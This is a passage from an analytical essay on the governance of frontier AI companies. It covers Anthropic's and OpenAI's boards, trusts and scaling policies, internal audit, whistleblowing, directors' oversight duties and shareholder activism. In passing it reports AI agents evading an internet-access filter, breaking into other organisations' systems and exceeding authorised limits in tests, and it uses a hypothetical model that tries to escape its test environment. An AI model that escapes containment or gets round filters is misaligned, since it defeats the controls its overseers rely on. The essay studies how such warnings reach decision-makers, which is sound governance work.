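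The argument about competitors depends on how much of the risk removed by a pause they would replace. Suppose a pause removes ten units of risk from Anthropic's own models but adds two by reducing the company's influence over industry standards. Total risk then rises by one unit if competitors replace nine of the ten, and falls by three if they replace five. Nobody has measured how much they would replace, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that the amount is high.

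Under the new policy, a pause is most likely when the company has least to lose by it, because a developer far ahead of its competitors can wait with less risk of being overtaken. That defeats much of the purpose of making a promise in advance. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, acknowledged the commercial advantage of releasing the best model early, but told TIME that the founders did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model they weren't sure was safe. On the other hand, a company that has stopped believing in a promise will probably break it under pressure, and the public is better off knowing that beforehand.

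The Long-Term Benefit Trust had no vote on the policy. Under earlier versions of it, the board approved changes after consulting the trustees. The trustees could have advised the directors to keep the promise and, if the directors refused, replaced the ones the trust had elected. According to incorporation documents that TIME saw, the trust was due to choose three of five directors from November 2024, more than a year before the change.

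As far as the public knows, the trustees did not object. They may have found the argument about competitors convincing, in which case even full control of the board would have made no difference. Their duty to balance interests also allowed them to agree.

### Why companies drift

Mission drift is the gradual weakening of a company's stated public purpose under commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called one form of it "amoral drift" and blamed it on how investors respond to takeover offers.

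Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth and plans to make the company more profitable by polluting. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution, so she would turn him down if the decision were hers alone. But she is one of thousands of shareholders, and her choice has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. That chance of preventing the pollution is worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Many others like her do the same, though they would all prefer a clean company. Directors who expect this may choose the dirtier strategy themselves to keep the bidder away.

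Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders through protective charter provisions, supervoting shares or a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of these. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the main danger came from "superstakeholders" rather than investors. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers whom the companies pay partly in shares. They gain from profit as investors do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or computing power.

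This would explain why OpenAI's directors lost even though they were protected from shareholders. But it is an interpretation, and the Harvard Law Review chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation. Sutskever's testimony, which came later, suggests that fear for the company mattered as well as fear for the value of its shares.

Other testimony supports the claim that OpenAI drifted. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, said the company had come to focus less on research and more on products. She worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than their predecessors. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of artificial general intelligence.

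Soon after the crisis, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued more broadly that companies serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. He added that nobody had yet designed a structure that reliably keeps a company from drifting from that purpose. He thought independence was not enough, because directors with no stake in profit may also have no particular reason to pursue safety. According to Board Agenda, he suggested outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives tied to the social goal, and thought the best hope was to make safety profitable.

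Tallarita also wanted directors to have more "cognitive distance", by which he meant seeing AI's risks differently from the people building it. He suspected that OpenAI's old board had too many AI experts for this, and that its new one might have too many conventional business people. The testimony fits his view of the old board poorly, because those directors disagreed strongly with management but were short of information and experience.

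Tallarita thought that only governments could handle catastrophic risk, partly because an AI system might become uncontrollable before a board could shut it down. Toner and McCauley reached a similar view after losing their board seats, writing in The Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of large profits.

Tallarita returned to the subject in November 2026, after Anthropic had published its prospectus, in the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). He and Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, discussed the company's trustees, its share classes and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He had also found nothing in the prospectus that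 explicitly left decisions about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

### Evidence that drift can be reversed

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company's board in 2025, although OpenAI had first proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company. This is evidence that drift is not inevitable. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offered stronger protection than the earlier proposals.

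This reversal counts against the strong form of the theory, but corporate governance did not bring it about alone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over the restructuring, and employees could not weaken that power by threatening to resign.

People inside the companies also sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, at a cost to themselves, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Managers may accept a delay once the danger is visible, so a board's power matters more when the danger is still uncertain and managers want to continue.

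### When a board can use its power

These cases suggest four conditions under which a formal power is likely to work. The conditions are hypotheses, because they come mostly from one crisis.

Directors need some information that does not pass through the chief executive. Toner should not have had to learn from Twitter about a major release. Independent staff could have spent several months checking Sutskever's memo, and their routine questions would have attracted less attention than a sudden investigation. OpenAI's directors could then have acted on tested evidence.

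Directors also need to stay united after the decision. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and by the following Monday one of them had signed the letter against the board. Anthropic's trust is weaker here than the usual count of four directors out of seven suggests, because it directly elects only three. It nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the seventh director sided with the chief executive over a release, the trustees could not replace that director on their own.

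Third, the board needs a replacement who can run the company and whom the staff will follow. OpenAI's directors tried Murati, then Shear, and briefly considered Anthropic's leaders. A board could prepare by getting to know several senior executives and agreeing in advance who would take over in an emergency. Boards already do this in case a chief executive falls ill, so the planning need not alarm anyone.

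Finally, employees should not lose large sums when the board chooses caution. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying them in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, typically over three years. Somebody would have to measure that record, and a board that had come to put profit ahead of safety could set easy targets. Three years may also be too short, because harm from today's research could appear much later.

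Another option is to raise money through two kinds of bond and pay staff more in cash. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. The other would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. The main obstacle is finding enough investors willing to accept the terms. A private start-up can sell the bonds only to institutions and wealthy individuals, but a listed company can also sell them to the public.

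A stock market listing also changes the employees' position. Once any restrictions on selling expire, they can sell their shares on the exchange and no longer depend on a single large sale that a boardroom crisis could cancel. Employees who have sold some shares and spread their savings have less to lose from a cautious decision, but those who keep most of their wealth in the company will see what the decision costs them in the share price the same day.

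## Who inside the company can stop a dangerous project

Directors can act only on the dangers they hear about, and the people who first notice a danger usually work several levels below them. Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a new model has tried to escape its sealed test environment. She can't stop the project herself, so her warning has to reach someone who can, and anyone along the way may drop or soften it.

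### Where a warning can get lost

If an employee reports that an AI model tried to escape during a test, her team leader hears about it first. He has a launch date to meet and may honestly believe that the test software is at fault. If he passes the warning on, the safety team may be too busy to reproduce what she saw. The team writes a summary for an executive, in which "tried to escape" may become "unexpected network activity". The chief executive then decides whether to tell the directors, who may not meet again for weeks.

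Suppose the team leader, the safety team, the executive and the chief executive each pass on 80% of serious warnings, which would be fairly conscientious. The share that reaches the board is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The directors never hear about most of the serious dangers, although nobody set out to hide them. If the company adds a confidential channel from staff to a director, and it carries half of all serious warnings, the board would hear about 70% of them, provided the new channel and the existing reporting route fail independently (1 − 0.59 × 0.5, where 0.59 is the share the existing route misses). In practice the two would often fail together, because an engineer who fears for her job may use neither.

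Before the Hugging Face break-in, the warning at OpenAI seems to have gone no further than the staff who assessed it and saw no need to halt the test. A way to bypass the chief executive would have helped only if someone had thought the warning serious enough to use it.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide the work of managing risk into three "lines of defence":

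- **Project teams** build the product and are responsible for the risks it creates.
- **A separate risk function** sets the rules, checks the teams' work and can challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer often leads it.
- **Internal audit** checks whether the project teams and the risk function are doing their jobs. It reports directly to the board, usually through a committee of directors.

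Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the 2021 survey paper on AI companies' governance, has applied this model to AI developers. In the example, the engineer's team would have to record what she saw, and the risk function could read the test logs without asking the team leader. The internal auditors would check the reporting, not the AI system itself. They might take fifty test logs from the past three months, count the incidents in them, and find out how many were reported to the risk function. That would probably come too late for this engineer's warning, but it would reveal a team that regularly failed to pass warnings on.

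Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit because it would give directors a more accurate picture of the risk. Internal auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports. He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that auditors may not know enough about AI to recognise bad practice. There is little direct evidence that the three-line model reduces risk, and companies that had all three lines have still had disasters.

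Anthropic has described its board, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, as the company's third line. This fits the three lines model poorly, because a board is supposed to receive the auditors' findings, and part-time directors can't go through test logs themselves. Two of the directors at the time were also Anthropic executives, so they would have been auditing their own decisions.

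Anthropic checks its own compliance with its safety policy, and its log of changes to that policy lists several lapses it found in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out everything a model can do, so they might have underestimated the danger. The company judged the risk minimal. It responded to the lateness by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but an independent auditor could have told the board whether the company was fixing the problem or relaxing the rule.

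### Ethics boards

Schuett has also studied ethics boards, groups of advisers who review a company's projects or counsel its directors. An ethics board could include people who have no stake in a launch. An ethics board's power depends on whether its decisions bind the company, who appoints and pays its members, and whether it can reach the directors without going through managers.

Ethics and advisory boards have a discouraging record. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after objections to two of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, did not consult its ethics board before announcing plans in 2022 to develop armed drones for use in schools. Nine of the board's members resigned. Their resignations put some pressure on the company, but they had no power to stop the project, and after leaving they could no longer monitor it.

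Meta's Oversight Board is stronger because it makes binding decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through a trust so that the company can't easily cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. But a typical ruling costs Meta very little, and nobody knows whether the company would have agreed to binding decisions about a product worth billions.

### Who decides on a release

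At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt the release.

The chief executive can therefore go ahead without anyone's consent. If the committee doesn't hear about a problem, or hears about it and can't agree, the release proceeds. If the committee had to approve each major release, delay or disagreement would instead hold the model back. But part-time directors would then have to approve dozens of routine updates, unless the rule covered only models much more capable than earlier ones.

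The committee's access to information has improved a little. Paul Christiano, a Foundation director, now attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Previously, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only Foundation director in that role.

Anthropic puts the decision in similar hands. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out this process:

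1. The company's specialists assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report. It covers every model that Anthropic has released, along with some that only its own staff use.
2. Other employees comment on the draft, and outside experts usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the "ultimate determination" about any plans to develop or release a model.
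4. They send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and the trust.

The directors and trustees normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

Anthropic's trustees can block a plan directly, without having to replace any directors, in one important case. The company might conclude that it should go ahead with a dangerous model because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

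Three things limit the exception. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so presumably judges whether the argument about competitors played a "major" role. The rule mentions only Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, and not the shorter analyses that Anthropic publishes when it releases a much more capable model in between. The board can also rewrite the whole policy without the trustees' consent.

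The officer is not very independent either. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of the founders who control the Class F share. He understands the models, but if he and Dario Amodei make the final decision together, the decision rests with two people who stand to gain a great deal from a profitable release.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan brings useful experience from an industry that must show a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, in the prospectus, the committee "helps oversee" the safety and security of models. This wording is much weaker than that for OpenAI's committee, which has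 explicit power to halt a release.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model's development or release should go ahead, and on what conditions. Another internal group, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks. Neither council is a committee of Alphabet's board. Google's safety framework lists both among the bodies that may review plans for a model that reaches a danger threshold, but doesn't specify which body makes the final decision.

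### How the written rules score

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The risk governance criteria covered who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and openness.

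Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk governance, the median company scored 20%, while a company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest among the four areas the researchers assessed. They suggest that governance is easier to improve than, say, the measurement of AI's dangers, because companies can copy methods that other industries use.

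Companies scored lowest on having independent ways to escalate warnings. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three other companies got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

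Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company with good auditors would score badly if its framework didn't mention them. A score could also be too high. Anthropic scored high for describing the officer's job in detail, but its score doesn't show that a founder had been doing that job. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026, which makes it possible to compare the written rules with what happened.

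On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run of that type stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

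Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities that summer, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved the start of the model's initial training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different measures, because a developer can postpone training its next model while still selling the one it has just finished.

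Public accounts attribute OpenAI's decisions to the company, and Anthropic's November delay to the company and its chief executive. Nothing public shows that the OpenAI Foundation's committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses, or that Anthropic's trustees or safety committee ordered any of Anthropic's. These bodies may have pressed for the pauses in private. Their power to intervene may also have influenced managers without being used, if managers acted early because they expected these bodies to step in otherwise. The companies could settle much of this by publishing when each committee first heard of the problem and whether it voted.

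Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's November decision. The company wanted to protect its model weights better (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and do more work on making the model behave as intended. It was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

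A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay is some evidence against this, though six weeks is short. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, also reports that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy just before it listed. If so, a written rule may have contributed to the delay. But Anthropic's policy has stated since April that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, so Amodei did not need a rule to pause.

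Money was not an immediate obstacle either. Sharma proposes that before boards approve any launch, they ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, so they know whether using their power to stop it would cause a financial crisis. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand when it filed its prospectus, and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $20 billion a quarter, and the cash would cover more than six quarters even if customers paid nothing. On these assumptions, Anthropic could afford a 90-day delay but not a pause of several years.

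### The directors' duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors some responsibility for finding out about problems. Under a doctrine named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors fail to monitor it. The shareholders must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or had one and deliberately ignored the reports it produced. Either way, they must prove the directors acted in bad faith, which is very hard. But bad faith is a form of disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot exempt directors from paying damages for it.

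For two decades, claims that directors had failed to oversee their companies almost always failed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received several reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the company's plants. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such findings. The court held that a company whose only product is food must have some system for telling the board about food safety, and that managers' dealings with inspectors were not enough.

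A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors did not discuss it regularly, and they relied on whatever managers chose to tell them. After the first crash, the board treated it largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the suit go ahead, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear staff concerns.

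A similar claim against an AI developer's directors would have to overcome several difficulties:

- **The company itself must lose something.** Harm to other people counts only if it leads to fines, damages or lost business.
- **Safety must be central to the business.** That should be easy to show at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Alphabet's and Meta's directors could point to all their other products.
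- **The company should have broken a law.** Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend the doctrine to ordinary business risk. In 2009, one of them dismissed this kind of claim against the directors of Citigroup over its losses on mortgages. The directors of an AI company would call a release a business risk too, unless a statute had required the safety work that they neglected.
- **The directors must have acted in bad faith.** OpenAI and Anthropic both have committees for safety, so shareholders could hardly argue that their boards made no effort. They would have to show that the directors knew about specific warnings and ignored them.

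The Hugging Face break-in makes the last point easier to prove in future, because OpenAI's directors now know that its agents can escape from a test. If a worse escape followed, and the minutes showed that the directors had never asked what managers had changed since July, shareholders would have a serious case. For now, the company's pauses are a good defence because they show that it reacted.

The doctrine's main practical effect is probably on what boards discuss. Shareholders can ask to see board minutes before they sue, and the lack of safety discussions in them was important evidence against the directors of both Blue Bell and Boeing. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise boards to discuss safety regularly and record that they did. In 2023, a Delaware judge held that executives have a duty of oversight within their own areas. An executive who knew that a model had tried to escape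 and deliberately kept this from the board could be personally liable.

But a board fulfills its duty to monitor even if it hears the engineer's warning, discusses it for an hour and approves the release anyway. The sums are also small compared with the profits. Boeing's settlement was about 1.2% of the $20 billion that a risky release added in the earlier example, and the directors did not pay it themselves.

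### Whistleblowing

An engineer whose team leader ignores her concerns can try reporting them to someone else. At Anthropic, staff may anonymously report a suspected breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy itself does not require this for complaints about the chief executive, the kind OpenAI's directors had to deal with in 2023.

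Anthropic's directors receive a summary of all reports every quarter. They get prompt notice of a report only if the company has confirmed it and it involves a material safety risk. If investigators wrongly dismissed an engineer's report, the board might not learn of it for three months.

The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. If Anthropic follows every step, and Amodei and the officer approve a model that the engineer thinks could kill people, she has no breach to report. She could still speak openly, since the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising it, and dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists revealed it. Such a clause is very effective at silencing people who have most of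 their wealth in the company's stock.

Anthropic also promises to show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a version with few deletions to all staff who have ordinary security clearance. This may help more than the formal channel. If the report claimed that no model had ever tried to leave its test environment, the engineer would know it was wrong, and so might several of her colleagues. They could compare notes and complain together, so she wouldn't have to take the large risk of contradicting an executive alone.

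### Outside reviewers

Reviewers from outside the company do not depend on it for promotion. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer for a Risk Report if a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review at any time, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer.

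This gives the trustees a source of information that the chief executive does not control. It suits them because most are not AI specialists, but they can choose specialists and ask them a question. The timetable is less helpful, because the directors could approve the report before they have read the review. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the directors decide, and may later require it.

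METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has examined one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low. This result is useful because the criticism suggests that METR was not only trying to please the company. The review does not show what Anthropic would do if a reviewer found that the risk was high.

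About once a year, Anthropic must also pay an outside firm to check whether it followed its own procedures. Like a financial audit, this review would catch a missing approval or a late report, but not a bad decision that followed the procedures.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside reviewer works mostly from a report the company has written. If an engineer's team leader never recorded her warning, it won't be in the report, and the reviewer won't know to ask about it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed addressing this by letting independent evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. An embedded evaluator could read the test logs and talk to the engineer. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

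Anthropic kept to this commitment in its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that it was the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that the company would carry out alone. Mathur reports that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, asked for a law requiring it of every frontier developer. Amodei's proposal would also let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risk they found unacceptable. No embedded evaluator was publicly known to have published findings by then, so there is no evidence yet of how the companies treat an evaluator who objects.

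Evaluators without a regulator's backing can't stop a project themselves, so their influence depends on whom they can warn. If they report to the chief executive, he or she can soften or ignore their warnings. They would be more useful if they had the right to go directly to the board's safety committee, and at Anthropic to the trustees, and to publish a warning if the company ignored it. They would also need protection from dismissal, because otherwise the company could keep replacing them until it found evaluators who agreed with it.

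Evaluators who spend every day in a developer's office tend to adopt its assumptions, and some will hope for a job there. The companies could rotate evaluators every year or so and bar them from joining the developer for a while afterwards. But a newcomer may need months to learn where important warnings get lost in a company that size.

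## How outsiders can change a company's governance

Founders and their lawyers wrote most of the rules described so far, and at several companies the same people can rewrite them. Premise 4 of the argument for reform is that people who care about catastrophic risk can get such rules changed. Few of those people sit on a board, so they need other leverage, such as votes, a legal claim or skills the company would struggle to replace.

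### How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, lets small shareholders put questions to all the others. Under its Rule 14a-8, the process works like this:

1. A shareholder sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words, some months before the annual meeting. She must have held $25,000 of stock for a year, or as little as $2,000 for three years.
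2. The company accepts the proposal or argues that the rule lets it leave the proposal out, for instance because it concerns day-to-day business.
3. If the proposal survives, the company prints it in the proxy statement, the document that it sends to all shareholders before the meeting. The board adds its reply.
4. The shareholders vote. The result is nearly always advisory.

The company pays to print and distribute shareholder proposals, so a convent or a small charity can afford to submit one. A proposal needs at least 5% of the votes to be resubmitted another year, according to Manifest's *Eliminating Environmental and Social* (2025), and the threshold rises if shareholders keep rejecting it.

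Shareholder proposals are getting harder to put on the ballot. Companies used to ask SEC staff whether they could safely exclude a proposal, but the staff stopped reviewing most of these requests for the 2026 season. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still reached the ballot, and seven in 2026, none of which did. According to Grogan-Fenn's *Shareholder Setback* (2025), Microsoft left out a proposal for an independent chairman in 2025 without waiting for the SEC's answer.

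In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include eligible shareholder proposals in their proxy statements. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law should decide the matter. Delaware law does not require companies to include these proposals. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies require shareholders to hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes to submit a proposal.

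Without the federal shareholder proposal rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to send her own materials to the other shareholders (Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*). At a conservative activist's request, Microsoft has agreed to keep the existing thresholds for shareholder proposals for one more year (CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026)).

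### What shareholders have voted for

The table shows recent votes on AI at four large companies, with the votes on equal voting rights for comparison. The last column estimates the result without the founders' supervoting shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates Alphabet's results by removing all the ten-vote shares, and the newsletter corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* estimates Meta's by removing Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

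| Company and year | Proposal | Support | Estimate without supervoting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
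| Amazon, 2026 | Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% | One vote per share |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 18.4% | One vote per share |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | Over 26% | One vote per share |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |

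The Microsoft figure comes from the proposal's supporters, in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They had a similar proposal on the ballot for 8 December 2026.

Supervoting shares clearly decided the votes on equal voting rights. But every AI proposal in the table would have failed without those shares too. The proposals at Amazon and Microsoft failed even though no founder there has extra votes. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

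None of these proposals was mainly about catastrophic risk. The one on Alphabet's audit committee came closest, but it concerned AI risks to the human rights of users and others, according to the text reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. So nobody knows how investors would vote on a proposal for a board committee with the power to halt a dangerous release, though the 3.7% result suggests support may be low.

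A losing vote can still have some effect. Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal. The board may have been trying to preempt criticism, or it may have wanted the committee anyway. The committee met only once that year. In Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026), one supporter of climate resolutions says the percentage of votes won matters less than the chance to signal concern. But a group that had tried to use investor pressure to enforce Canadian companies' climate promises found that it "only works at the margins".

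### How much outside support it would take

Suppose insiders hold a fraction *f* of the votes and oppose a proposal, and everybody votes. To reach half of the total, the proposal needs this share of the outsiders' votes:

0.5 / (1 − *f*)

If insiders hold 20% of the votes and oppose a shareholder proposal, it needs 62.5% of the outside votes to pass, which is hard but possible. If they hold 40%, it needs 83%. If they hold more than half, outsiders can't pass it on their own. Alphabet's founders held 52.9% of the votes at the 2026 meeting, Zuckerberg held 60.8% at Meta, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1%.

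Outside shareholders have less power at actual meetings than their shares would give them, because some of them don't vote. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the typical proposal. Shares with ten votes each carried 8.36 billion of those, if their holders all voted, which left 4.01 billion for everyone else. Even if all those outside votes had supported a proposal, it would have received only 32.4%. The equal voting proposal got 31.1%, very close to that maximum.

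Alphabet's outside shareholders could win only if the founders disagreed. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. If Brin supported a proposal, Page opposed it, and everybody voted, it would need about 52% of the other shareholders' votes. An activist with a limited budget should probably spend it on persuading one founder.

### Terms that investors can set before a listing

Investors have more leverage over a start-up than over a listed company, because an investor in an early round can ask for a board seat or a veto over changes to the charter. Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, joined the same year. In 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman.

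Venture investors lose most of these rights when the company goes public, because they usually hold them through preferred shares, which convert automatically into common shares at that point. A safety term lasts only if the company writes it into the charter or attaches it to a class of shares that survives the listing, as Anthropic did with its trust's shares.

Investors can also ask for a sunset, a date on which the founders' extra votes expire. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends a maximum of seven years. Anthropic's founders have no such date, but The Straits Times reports that their special share starts to lose its power when no more than two of the founders or their successors remain. A founder who resigns, sells too many shares or commits misconduct can lose their place. But if successors can fill the empty places, the arrangement may outlast the careers of all seven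 founders.

Competition between investors makes safety terms harder to get. A fund that insists on a sunset clause can lose its place to a fund that doesn't, and the best-known AI companies have had many offers. Safety terms are easiest to get in the first round, when money is scarce and the founders may want them too.

### Why attorneys general had power over OpenAI

A charity has no owners, and its directors hold its property for a public purpose. Since the public cannot easily sue the directors, the law lets a state's attorney general do so. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and operated and held assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over it.

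The nonprofit's most valuable assets were its control of the company and its claim to profits above the investors' caps. When OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that the nonprofit give up control, either official could have asked a court to block the plan or reverse it later. OpenAI needed to avoid a long dispute because SoftBank, its largest new investor, had reserved the right to reduce its investment if the company did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

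Several groups urged the two attorneys general to act. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, unions and foundations, pressed him to protect the charity's assets. Meta, a competitor, also asked him to stop the conversion. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain published an open letter from former OpenAI employees, law professors and scientists, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

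It is hard to tell how much the campaigns contributed. In his October 2025 statement, the California Attorney General said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, so the investigation began before most of the public pressure. But the campaigners gave officials detailed legal arguments and made a quiet settlement politically awkward.

The campaigners got continued nonprofit control and the rule on safety decisions, but not separate boards. The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the caps.

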